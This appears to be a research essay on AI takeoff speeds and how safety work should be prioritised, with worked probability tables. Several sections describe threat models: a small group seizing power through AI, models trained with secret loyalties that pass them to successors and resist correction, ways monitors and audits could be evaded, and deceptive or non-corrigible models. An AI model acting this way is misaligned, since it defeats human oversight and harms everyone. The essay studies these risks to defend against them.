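A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would gain such an advantage.

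He argues from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a three-year lead might give the same advantage. If it becomes 100 times as fast, less than four months might be enough. A company could build its lead by using everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it wouldn't have to produce more ideas than the rest of the world combined.

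Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. By METR's figures, Anthropic gains about 15 points a year on the capability index. At that pace, a company 7.5 points ahead of its rival has a six-month lead. If both companies' pace doubles, the same 7.5 points give a three-month lead. To stay six months ahead, the leader has to widen the gap to 15 points, which is hard when most of its progress comes from public research that helps its rival equally.

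Under the corrected argument, one company could still gain a decisive lead if it produces a large part of the progress itself. Kokotajlo thinks 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Automating AI research could bring a company closer to that share, because its progress would depend more on its own AI workers and less on published papers.

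Imitation and theft make it harder for one company to keep a large lead. A company that hides its best products gives up revenue it could spend on more computing power, and employees take ideas with them when they leave. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Yet stolen knowledge takes time to use. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. A rival that took even a quarter as long to exploit stolen AI research would miss most of an 18-month takeoff. Theft could also give dangerous capabilities to people with no interest in maintaining a balance of power.

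Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead and easily win a war, but he did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could use AI-assisted lobbying and activism to control it. He usually imagines that AI systems have already taken over the company by then. Gaining control this way would take a much smaller advantage than defeating the rest of the world, and the company's influence at home would matter more than its lead over foreign rivals.

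### How a small group could use AI to seize power

AI that can replace soldiers, officials and technical staff would make a coup easier, because fewer people could expose the plan or refuse to help. A group with exclusive use of a company's best models might give them illegal orders, or train them to serve the group while they appeared to work for everyone.

The second method is to give a model a *secret loyalty*, so that it advances a particular person's or organisation's interests without telling its users or auditors. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this concern is already more than theoretical. Researchers can train open-weight models to have simple secret loyalties that tests miss if they examine only the models' answers. One deployed model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive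 questions, though that alone doesn't show that anyone intended to seize power.

An attacker could use one compromised model to compromise its successors. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* describes an insider who tells an automated AI researcher to train a secret loyalty into a new model and make it resist later correction. Once models can do AI research without people, each can pass the loyalty to the next. The models could then wait for years before acting on it, so a gradual series of releases might give no warning.

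The post considers secret loyalties easier to defend against than accidental misalignment:

- The attacker probably has to give an AI researcher written instructions, which monitors can look for.
- Testers can check for loyalty to specific people. The post estimates about 25 high-priority suspects, plus 500 to 2,000 company insiders of lower priority.
- Catching an attacker makes another attempt by the same person much harder, whereas catching one misaligned model leaves the cause in place.
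- Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same person, so they can check one another's work.

These defences work well against ordinary employees but much less well against the post's main concerns, senior executives and foreign intelligence agencies. Executives may be able to bypass monitoring, and intelligence agencies can be hard to remove from a company's network. Checking one company's model against another's also stops working if one company pulls far ahead, which is more likely than not according to the post.

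### Who has the motive and means to act

The judgements below compare the main remedies by whether those with the power to act also want to.

| Remedy | Who has the means? | Do they have a motive? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety standards | Companies | Yes, if they think the risk is high | May leave them free to race |
| A common limit on research speed | Governments | Mixed, because they fear foreign rivals | Hard to enforce between countries |
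| Liability for harm | Lawmakers and courts | Yes, once there are victims | Nobody may be able to pay after a catastrophe |
| Security against theft | Companies and intelligence agencies | Strong | Can protect one company's dominance |
| Checks for secret loyalties | Companies, auditors and rivals | Strong, except when leaders are the attackers | Depends on access to training records |
| Wide access to AI | Companies | Strong while they compete for customers | Makes misuse easier |

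The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an example of shared standards. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, use outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, if audits led every lab to raise safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. This result probably exaggerates the problem, because the model leaves out customers' payments and the labs in it would have no compute left to serve customers.

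Perfect liability would make each lab bear all the danger its research adds, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent in Gan's model. Real liability can't do this because a company can't pay for a disaster that destroys it and many of the people it owes. Liability is better suited to smaller harms such as break-ins, where having to pay a large sum could lead a company to fix the cause before it becomes more dangerous.

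Extra effort can most easily make a difference in security and checks for secret loyalties. A company wants to protect its models from thieves and disloyal employees, and it controls the systems it has to secure. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends strict access controls, logs that insiders can't alter, and exercises in which outside teams try to poison leading models. It also proposes a centre where developers and US national security agencies would share information about threats. The logs would protect against the company's own leaders only if they went to someone those leaders can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor with a legal right to see them.

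Governments have the authority to limit the speed of AI development but may not want to. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are accelerating their investment in AI despite acknowledging the potential for global catastrophe. Officials may also be tempted to use a powerful AI against their domestic opponents. Extra work on this part of the problem could achieve a great deal if it led to a binding rule, but it is much less likely to succeed than a security project inside a willing company.

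### Where the remedies conflict

Reducing the number of developers would make a common rule easier to enforce. Gan's formula implies that a single lab would move as slowly as three labs bound by the rule, because it would have no rival and would bear all the danger itself. But the model leaves out what a monopoly might do with its power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that a single project would have less reason to sell its best systems, and that fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty. Merging Western companies might also provoke China to speed up. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, and thinks nobody should be confident that it would be good.

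The effect on security is also uncertain. If three companies each had an independent 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be about 27 percent. A single project would be safer only if its own risk stayed below 27 percent. It could afford better protection, but it would also attract more determined attacks.

Openness creates a similar conflict. If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set. But foreign rivals and criminals could read the discoveries too. Companies can avoid much of that danger by publishing safety research and selling access to models they still monitor, while keeping the weights and the most dangerous methods secret. Customers then share in the benefits and can do more to restrain a powerful developer, although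 the developer can still cut them off.

The best compromise is to keep at least three independent developers and put them all under the same legal limit on research speed. If two developers' models give conflicting results about whether a system is safe, a third developer's model can be used to check the evidence, which can prevent a deadlock. The law should also guarantee outside auditors access to each developer's internal models, so that none can secretly build a decisive lead. The law has to take effect before one company pulls far ahead, while the others can still help enforce it. Governments should accept the same audits for the models they use, since an official who controls the only unaudited AI could use it to seize power.

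## Subtracting the safety work that would happen anyway

Companies and governments may adopt many of these protections without outside help, because in a gradual takeoff they can see the dangers too. Such a takeoff could have a high chance of going well and still leave little for one more researcher or donor to add. Suppose someone invents a way to catch dishonest models that cuts the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. If the leading companies would have invented it two months later anyway, the inventor has contributed only the benefit of having it two months sooner.

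This is why the argument for gradual-takeoff worlds needs its sixth premise, that other people will not do all of the work.

### Wanting a slow takeoff but preparing for a fast one

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded in 2014 that technical researchers should aim most of their work at fast takeoffs. They expected that in a slow takeoff, concern about AI would spread through society, as concern about climate change has, and lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know by then what kind of AI they faced, which could make their work several times more valuable. Work done in 2014 would be a tiny part of that total, whereas in a fast takeoff early work might be most of the safety work available.

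Cotton-Barratt and Ord still thought a slow takeoff was safer, so they advised people to push for one whenever they could influence the speed. This advice can conflict with preparing for a fast takeoff. AI modelled closely on the brain might be especially hard to understand and control, so someone preparing for a fast takeoff might oppose building it. But if nobody understood it well, it might also be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. They therefore thought it reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a technical project, but a mistake to assume one when choosing an overall strategy.

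The post's advice on technical work depends on how much total effort a gradual takeoff would attract. A comment on the post suggests plotting the success curve against the logarithm of total work. Each doubling of the work then moves the world the same distance along the horizontal axis, so one extra researcher matters less when many others are already working. Suppose a gradual takeoff is 85 percent likely and has an even chance of going well, while a jump has a 10 percent chance of going well. Research aimed at the gradual takeoff then takes priority only if people would do less than about 16 times as much total work in that scenario as they would before a jump. If they would do 100 times as much, work on jumps has more than six times the priority.

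The chances of success in this example are invented, but it shows why the length of the takeoff matters. Over several years, new money, new researchers and AI assistants could easily multiply safety work by 16. A six-month takeoff would leave no time to train newcomers, so most of the increase would have to come from AI, and people might be unable to check much of that work. The case for aiming at jumps is therefore much weaker if the alternative is a short gradual takeoff. That case also assumes that an hour of work is equally useful in both scenarios, although lessons from today's models are more likely to carry over in a gradual takeoff.

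One commenter thought a fast takeoff was too unlikely to justify concentrating on it, and suggested focusing on takeoffs that last a few years. The commenter added that the first people to work on a slow takeoff might have a lasting influence on how society approaches it. The point about early influence is a good reply for work on institutions. For example, the terms on which AI companies now give evaluators access could become the standard for later evaluators.

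Early institutional work can also go to waste. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* points out that AI may change the world so much before it becomes superhuman that earlier policy work is irrelevant by the time it is needed. This was a serious worry in 2014, when the takeoff might have been decades away, but it is less serious if the takeoff could be over within two years.

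### Finding what later researchers will miss

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a different answer in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022). If takeoff is fast, he argues, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who already worry about it will do most of the alignment research. They can pick a technical problem and try to solve it. If takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will first appear in ordinary products, and companies will put a lot of work into them. People who start early should then work out which parts of the problem the larger group of later researchers will neglect.

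Shlegeris changed his view of several well-known proposals for this reason, including having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems and having two systems debate in front of a human judge. He had thought of these as inventions that others might never have come up with. He later decided that developers would obviously try the simple versions, and that the early researchers' real contribution was working out how far such methods could go.

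His prediction has held up well. Companies now use AI to monitor agents, grade answers and read transcripts. It is still unclear how far people can trust these methods, because research agents are not yet good enough at spotting one another's cheating. A researcher in 2022 would have added little by inventing a basic AI grader and more by studying how graders fail, since companies need those results now.

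A reader of the post objected that waiting for more researchers to join has a downside even in a slow takeoff. Some research takes years no matter how many people work on it, and a six-year project begun at the start of a five-year takeoff would finish too late. The reader added that new ideas need time to spread, as evolution and plate tectonics took decades to win wide acceptance. Another commenter replied that bias in machine learning had become a standard concern within about five years, but the reader answered that there was still no universally accepted set of safeguards against it. Slow research can therefore be worth starting early even if others would eventually take it up.

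### What companies have a reason to pay for

Predicting what safety work others will neglect requires some idea of why companies fund it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) describes a company that spends on safety until another dollar there would earn no more than a dollar spent on capabilities. Safety work benefits the company by protecting its brand and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation. Suppose an outside group spends $10 million on tests, and the company would otherwise have paid $8 million for similar ones. The outside money has added only $2 million of testing, and the company can spend its own $8 million on capabilities.

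The post goes too far in concluding that extra commercially useful work has roughly no effect. Outsiders may work faster or more carefully, and published results help companies that would never have paid for them.

A company will also stop paying for safety sooner than many outsiders would. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives two reasons: the developer may think misalignment is less likely, and it may count commercial gains that outsiders don't share. For example, a costly safeguard that seems worthwhile if it prevents a one-in-ten chance of disaster will seem wasteful to someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand.

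*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorizes 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It also considers whether each category of research would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Company's main reason to do it |
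|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Understanding models' inner workings | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help with rules on explaining decisions |
| Reliability in unusual situations | 10 | Lets customers use AI where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Provides evidence to show regulators |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak, because restrained agents may be less useful |
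| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Little |

Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to stay neglected without outside funding: interactions between AI systems, small demonstrations of deception that researchers can use to test safety methods, and systems designed to be safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs of how they will behave.

However, an area can quickly stop being neglected. Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has had a strong reason to study how its agents behave in groups. Methods for controlling untrustworthy models also had no papers in 2024, but Delaney and colleagues did not list them among the areas likely to stay neglected, and OpenAI now spends heavily on monitoring. The count leaves out unpublished research, which probably makes some areas look more neglected than they are.

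Other gaps persist because outsiders can't get the data. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities. Only 4 percent of the company papers and 6 percent of the academic ones dealt with high-stakes problems in deployed AI, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial uses. Companies have records of how people use their models but may not want to publicise what goes wrong. Universities would need access to those records before more funding could do much good. Universities also do a shrinking share of safety research as companies and better-resourced nonprofits do more of it, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

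### Applying the test to two projects

Shlegeris's advice can be turned into a procedure for judging a proposed project:

1. Name the problem and the latest date at which a solution would still help.
2. Predict who else will be working on it by then, and what they would gain from solving it.
3. Estimate what they will have finished by that date and what they will have left out.
4. Check that you have the skills, data and access to do the missing part.
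5. Count only the difference your work would make, including what the people you replace would do instead.

Suppose a team wants to train AI agents to stay within their authorised tasks. Every major developer needs to solve this, because customers won't trust an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI gave up the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of this fault. If companies would find a good method in ten months and the team could publish one in eight, the team's work would make a method available two months sooner. Those two months matter a great deal if, in month nine, developers release agents that need the method, but very little if such agents are 18 months away.

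The team could probably do more good by designing tests. AISI's tests, for example, found attacks by GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's own test had missed. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to make evaluations too easy, so outside tests are valuable even when companies spend heavily on their own. Many people already work on keeping agents within their tasks, but far fewer independently check the results.

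Another team might study what happens when agents from different developers bargain, share information or copy one another's mistakes. Each company can monitor its own agents but can't see its rivals' records, and much of the harm may fall on other people. A company gains little from solving its half of the problem if the other half remains. If no company would start for three years and the team could produce useful results in 18 months, those results would come at least 18 months before any company's.

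Access is the main difficulty for this project. The team could start with publicly available models in simulated markets, then ask companies to record incidents in a common format so that investigators can combine the records. It should repeat the second step every few months, because one public accident between two companies' agents could bring in far more money and staff than the team has. If that happens, the team should hand over what it has learned and look for the next gap.

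### When solving a problem might do harm

Some critics go further and argue that work on easily understood problems can make things worse. Wei Dai's *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI while they know a legible problem is unsolved, so solving it lets them deploy sooner. But they may deploy despite an illegible problem because they don't recognise it. Work on legible problems could therefore bring deployment forward while illegible ones remain unsolved, which would give it low or even negative value.

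OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 fits this account, since its leaders could see the model's faults. But a commenter doubted that leaders would always wait, and expected competition to push them to deploy a system even if they knew it had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If so, solving a problem that everybody understands could prevent a disaster. Wei Dai's argument is most useful as a reason to make obscure problems clear to the people who decide on releases.

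*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* raises a similar worry about warning signs. Accidents make companies and governments more concerned, which leads to more safety work, and that work then reduces both accidents and concern. Extra safety work therefore only displaces work that would have happened anyway. The post concludes that companies should perhaps wait to use methods for controlling untrustworthy models, because larger accidents now might bring about a treaty before AI can take over.

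The first part of this argument has some support, since OpenAI changed its training plans only after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. But the inference is dangerous because it requires someone to know when AI becomes able to take over, and companies already struggle to tell whether a model has crossed much simpler thresholds. People also need to practice using controls before they can rely on them. A safer way to use the same insight is to fund work that doesn't hide accidents. The post recommends two examples, methods for verifying treaties and advocacy groups with proposals ready for the next accident.

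### Where trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth divides possible futures by whether trial and error works, whatever the speed of takeoff. In most fields, people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If that is enough to align AI, humanity probably survives, because companies will do it anyway, training away the faults that customers and engineers report. AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where this process fails, so Wentworth thinks people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those worlds.

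The conclusion depends on how much effort would achieve in each kind of world as well as on where the danger lies, because a world can be very dangerous and also beyond help. Suppose trial and error is enough in 40 percent of possible worlds and fails in the other 60 percent. Work that makes it succeed in another 2 percent of possible worlds is then about as valuable as work that raises the chance of survival by just over three percentage points in all the worlds where it fails.

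A critic made a similar point in the comments on Wentworth's post, arguing that survival requires trial and error to work above some threshold. Human feedback fixes some faults and hides others, so research on it might help a world reach that threshold, or reveal a failure early enough for people to develop a better method. Wentworth replied that such borderline worlds are rare, because ordinary commerce supplies so much trial and error that a little more would almost never decide the outcome. The critic answered that borderline worlds could still be the best ones to focus on even if they were only 5 percent of the total.

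Recent events partly support the critic. AISI's tests revealed behaviour in GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI's had missed, so commerce does not supply all the useful trial and error. Outsiders can therefore add something, but this does not show that their addition would ever make the difference between survival and catastrophe. Wentworth's general rule is that doing slightly more of what everyone already does is seldom the best use of effort. That is still good advice, and it agrees with Shlegeris's.

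Trial and error can fail as easily in a gradual takeoff as after a sudden jump. In one of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. They remove the messages and leave the errors, so the executive's figures improve but customers still have the same problems. Wentworth thinks training on human ratings has the same flaw, because it rewards a model whenever people overlook a fault. In another example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb, and years of normal use might never reveal the danger.

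A gradual takeoff also limits how many attempts people get. One commenter observed that the number of attempts before an irreversible catastrophe matters more than speed, and that the problem keeps changing as the systems improve. People may fix one fault just as another appears in the next generation of systems.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) allows a rough estimate of how much depends on takeoff speed. It describes a careful team that starts with an AI of roughly human ability and tries to make it fully *corrigible*, meaning that it reliably accepts correction and shutdown. The chance of ruining the attempt is 25 percent for a sudden rise in capability, 50 percent for deception, and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility is. If these dangers are independent, the team succeeds about 11 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3).

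Without a sudden rise in capability, the chance of success increases only to 15 percent. Halving the danger from confusion while leaving the other dangers unchanged would raise it to 24 percent. These figures are tentative, and Wentworth is more pessimistic because training rewards an AI for looking corrigible and can't directly reward the right reasoning inside it. But on either view, most of the danger remains when takeoff is gradual. Someone persuaded by Wentworth has good reason to work on hidden faults and badly defined goals, and much less reason to concentrate on sudden jumps.

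Work on these problems also has to be work that would not happen anyway. Wentworth values research on models' inner workings because it can expose faults that trial and error would miss, but such research was already the second most common subject in the companies' papers. An outsider who wants to add to it should look for questions that companies have little reason to study, such as whether a method for detecting deception would still work on a model that another developer had trained to evade it.

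## Comparing the scenarios with numbers

Subtracting work that would happen anyway lowers the priority of gradual takeoffs. The example below shows how much must be subtracted to change the ranking. The probabilities roughly follow the earlier estimates, counting most takeoffs of two or three years as long. The gains are invented figures for how much one extra programme of safety work would raise the chance of a good outcome in each scenario, before allowing for other people's efforts.

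| Scenario | Probability | Gain if the scenario is real | Probability × gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 10% | 0.05 percentage points | 0.005 |
| Short gradual takeoff | 50% | 0.20 points | 0.10 |
| Long gradual takeoff | 40% | 0.15 points | 0.06 |

The last column shows the result of the priority formula, assuming that a good outcome is equally valuable in every scenario. The short gradual takeoff scores highest, at 0.10. For the jump to match that, the programme would have to add 1 percentage point there, because 10 percent of 1 is 0.10. That is five times the gain in a short gradual takeoff and 20 times the gain assumed for a jump. The long gradual takeoff is much closer and would match the short one with a gain of 0.25 points instead of 0.15.

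### What would change the ranking

Suppose others would do half of the programme's work anyway in a gradual takeoff, but none of it before a jump. The gradual gains fall to 0.10 and 0.075 points, and the products to 0.05 and 0.03. The gain in the jump scenario would now have to be 0.5 points for its product to match that of the short gradual takeoff, which is still ten times the assumed figure.

The short gradual takeoff would lose its advantage over the jump if others did 95 percent of the work, and the long one would lose it at 92 percent. If the value of one programme falls in proportion to the total amount of work, that total would have to grow 20-fold in the short takeoff and 12-fold in the long one. A 12-fold increase is plausible in a long takeoff, but a 20-fold increase within six months would depend almost entirely on AI.

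The next table keeps the halved gains and varies the chance of a jump. Short and long gradual takeoffs share the remaining probability in the same ratio as before.

| Chance of a jump | Jump | Short gradual | Long gradual | Gain the jump needs to match the short gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.50 points |
| 20% | 0.010 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.22 points |
| 33% | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.11 points |
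| 50% | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.06 points |
| 70% | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.02 points |

The jump ranks first if its probability is above about 53 percent, and someone persuaded by Yudkowsky's threshold argument might well think it is. The order of the two gradual takeoffs is less secure, because the long one ranks higher if it is more than a third likelier than the short one.

The gains matter more than the probabilities, and they are much harder to estimate. Few informed people would change the 10 percent chance of a jump to 2 percent or 90 percent on the present evidence. But nobody can estimate the effect of a safety programme to within a factor of ten, and underestimating the gain in the jump scenario by that much would be enough to cancel the short gradual takeoff's lead.

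### Forethought's estimate for different dates

The closest published estimate is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill that also appeared as *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, rather than scenarios with different takeoff speeds.

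The note counts two kinds of benefit, preventing an AI takeover and improving a future without one. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and K the value of a future without one, where 0 is the value of a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If the work changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the total gain is

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

Suppose a project raises P from 0.80 to 0.82 and K from 0.50 to 0.55. Preventing takeovers adds 0.02 × 0.50, or 0.010. Improving futures without a takeover adds 0.82 × 0.05, or 0.041. The total gain is 0.051, and most of it comes from improving those futures.

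The formula guards against the common error of counting one benefit twice. Preventing a takeover also keeps people in charge of their governments, but adding a separate entry for saving democracy would count that benefit again. K already describes futures without a takeover, so a project that only prevents takeovers leaves it unchanged. Two projects can also share a benefit. If an evaluator's warning and a company's rule about pausing prevent a disaster only in combination, giving each full credit counts the gain twice.

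The note favours dates between two and ten years away for work to prevent a takeover, and tentatively favours dates more than ten years away for work that improves futures without one.

### Checking the appendix

The estimated premium of 30 to 50 percent for 2035 over 2027 comes from multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions holding. *Extreme concentration of power* here means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources.

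| Chance of | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough powerful people having good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those people reflecting well and reaching good compromises | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
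| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The multiplication is correct. Using the unrounded products, the 2035 future is worth 31 percent more on Taylor's figures and 56 percent more on MacAskill's.

The appendix prints 0.14 for 2045, but Taylor's four probabilities for that date multiply to about 0.157. The 2035 future is therefore worth about 75 percent more than the 2045 one on Taylor's figures, not 93 percent more. The correction doesn't change the order of the three dates or affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

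The table also seems to differ from the text on why 2035 is better. According to the note, the main problem with an early date is extreme concentration of power. But in either author's estimates, the row for that risk accounts for less than a fifth of the difference between 2027 and 2035 (measured in logarithms, since the factors multiply). Most of the difference comes from the last two factors. Milder concentrations of power, with perhaps 100 people in control, also affect those factors, so the note's explanation may still be partly right. Taylor describes the numbers for both factors as "illegible guesses".

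According to the paper itself, the result deserves little weight, because a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first.

### What carries over to takeoff speed

The estimates apply only partly to takeoff speed. Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower, and some of the advantages it attributes to a later takeoff, such as a lower risk of coups, come from that slowness. A gradual takeoff would have these advantages whenever it began.

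Much of the difference between 2027 and 2035, however, comes from the eight years before the takeoff starts, when scientists would learn more, other countries might overtake the United States, and the safety field would grow. A long takeoff that began tomorrow would start with the same people and governments as a short one. The note estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At those rates, its resources would grow between 2.1-fold and sixfold in eight years, but by only 15 to 40 percent during an 18-month takeoff.

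The 30 to 50 percent figure is therefore best used to test the worked example. If success in a long gradual takeoff is worth 50 percent more, the long takeoff's product after the halving rises from 0.03 to 0.045, just below the 0.05 for a short one. Success would have to be worth 67 percent more for the two products to be equal. The true premium for a longer takeoff could be smaller than Forethought's, because it leaves out the years of preparation, or larger, because China would have less time to take the lead.

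A second published calculation, in the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's 2026 post *Timelines to what?*, also uses dates and depends even more heavily on one guess. It weights each period by the share of important decisions about AI that people will make in it, and by how much one person's work can affect those decisions.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage multiplier | Share after weighting |
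|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The multipliers come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and the post acknowledges that they may be completely wrong. If the multiplier for the years before 2029 were 1 instead of 3, their share would fall from 44 to 20 percent. Those years have the largest share only if their multiplier is above about 1.7.

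### A safer scenario can have lower leverage

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff in which a developer moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. In the model, this programme has more leverage when the takeoff is more dangerous. It cuts a 75 percent chance of catastrophe to 51 percent, a reduction of 24 percentage points, but cuts a 25 percent chance to 14 percent, a reduction of 11 points.

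In both cases, the programme roughly halves the total hazard over the takeoff. If it halved the hazard exactly, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise to the square root of its original value. That is a gain of about 2.5 percentage points when the starting risk is 5 percent and 9 points when it is 99 percent. The gain is largest, at 25 points, when the starting risk is 75 percent.

The S-shaped success curve instead puts the greatest leverage at 50 percent risk. The two models match at the extremes but differ for the worlds in between, which most of the argument is about. If a short gradual takeoff has a 60 percent risk and a long one has a 30 percent risk, the short one ranks first under Gan's model. It also ranks first on the S-shaped curve, but with only about 14 percent more leverage.

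The length of a takeoff could also affect leverage directly. Gan tested this by doubling the takeoff from 18 to 36 months while keeping the starting risk at 75 percent. In one version of the model, safety research becomes more productive over time, but half of its lessons stop applying to later systems. In that version, an immediate one-year pause for safety research cut the risk by 44.8 percentage points in the shorter takeoff and 43.8 in the longer one. This is weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because Gan calibrated both takeoffs so that a similar pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent, which largely determines the result.

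### A researcher, a grant and a law

The ranking also depends on how quickly a resource can have an effect. If a takeoff begins now, an experienced researcher can start immediately, but a grant spent over two years will have paid for only half its work by month 12. In an 18-month takeoff, work that finishes after that may come too late to change anything. A new law might have a 25 percent chance of taking effect in time during a short takeoff and an 80 percent chance during a long one.

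| Resource | Share that arrives in time, short / long | Product, short gradual | Product, long gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher available now | 100% / 100% | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| Grant spent over two years | 50% / 100% | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| New law | 25% / 80% | 0.013 | 0.024 |

These figures come from applying the assumed shares to the halved gains in the worked example. They can be used to compare scenarios for each resource, but not to compare a law with a researcher, because the two cost different amounts and could achieve different things. The researcher does more good in a short takeoff, while the grant and the law do more good in a long one. The grant's ranking changes if more than 60 percent of its work would be ready in time.

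This matches Forethought's advice that people who can start now should focus on early automation and funders should focus on dates closer to 2035. A grant that paid for AI systems to do research could avoid the delay of recruiting and training people, because once one system could do the job, the funder could pay for any number of equally skilled copies. If people could check the copies' work, this kind of grant would suit a short takeoff almost as well as a human researcher does.

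Delay can also outweigh a large improvement in skill. *Timelines to what?* considers someone who could start a policy job now or first take a two-year master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective until 2036. If only the share of important decisions matters, the degree scores slightly higher, at 63 (45 percent of decisions × 1.4) against 60 for starting now. After weighting for leverage, starting now scores 87 and the degree 60. The degree would have to double the person's effectiveness to make up for the delay.

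People in different positions should therefore plan for different scenarios even if they agree on the probabilities. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney recommends that staff at leading AI companies and in important government posts focus on very short timelines, and that secondary-school students focus on longer ones. Delaney also thinks US policy work is useful on almost every timeline. This is more plausible for work with officials who can already act than for work on a bill Congress has yet to debate.

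Treating "gradual" as "long" also distorts the estimate for a new law the most. Someone told that a takeoff has a 90 percent chance of being gradual might assume years of warning in all of those cases. The law's combined product would then be 0.054 instead of about 0.037, an overestimate of nearly half. The AI Futures Project's forecasts, as Gan reports them, show how widely the length of a takeoff could vary. The median time from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts is 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentile is 3.6 to 15.5 years.

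### Work that helps in every scenario

People don't have to bet on one scenario, though comparing scenarios one at a time can suggest that they do. The programme in the worked example helps in all three, and its products after the halving add up to 0.085 points. A project that helps only in a short gradual takeoff would have to add 0.17 points there to do as much good, whereas the general programme adds 0.10 there. Specialising is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the work at least 70 percent more effective in that scenario.

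Protecting model weights from theft, for example, doesn't require betting on one scenario. It helps both a company that has to stop suddenly and one that wants to keep its lead through a long pause. Some specialised work is also easier to redirect than the rest. Delaney points out that people who prepare for a short timeline can change plans if AI develops more slowly, whereas people who prepare for a long one may have no time to change. The main exceptions are projects such as building a community, which take years however urgent they are.

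Even slow research may have some value in a short takeoff. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to capable AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. How well this works depends on how clearly people understand the problem by then and whether they can recognise a correct answer. A group with a ten-year agenda could prepare for an early handover by writing down its open questions, failed approaches, and the tests a solution must pass.
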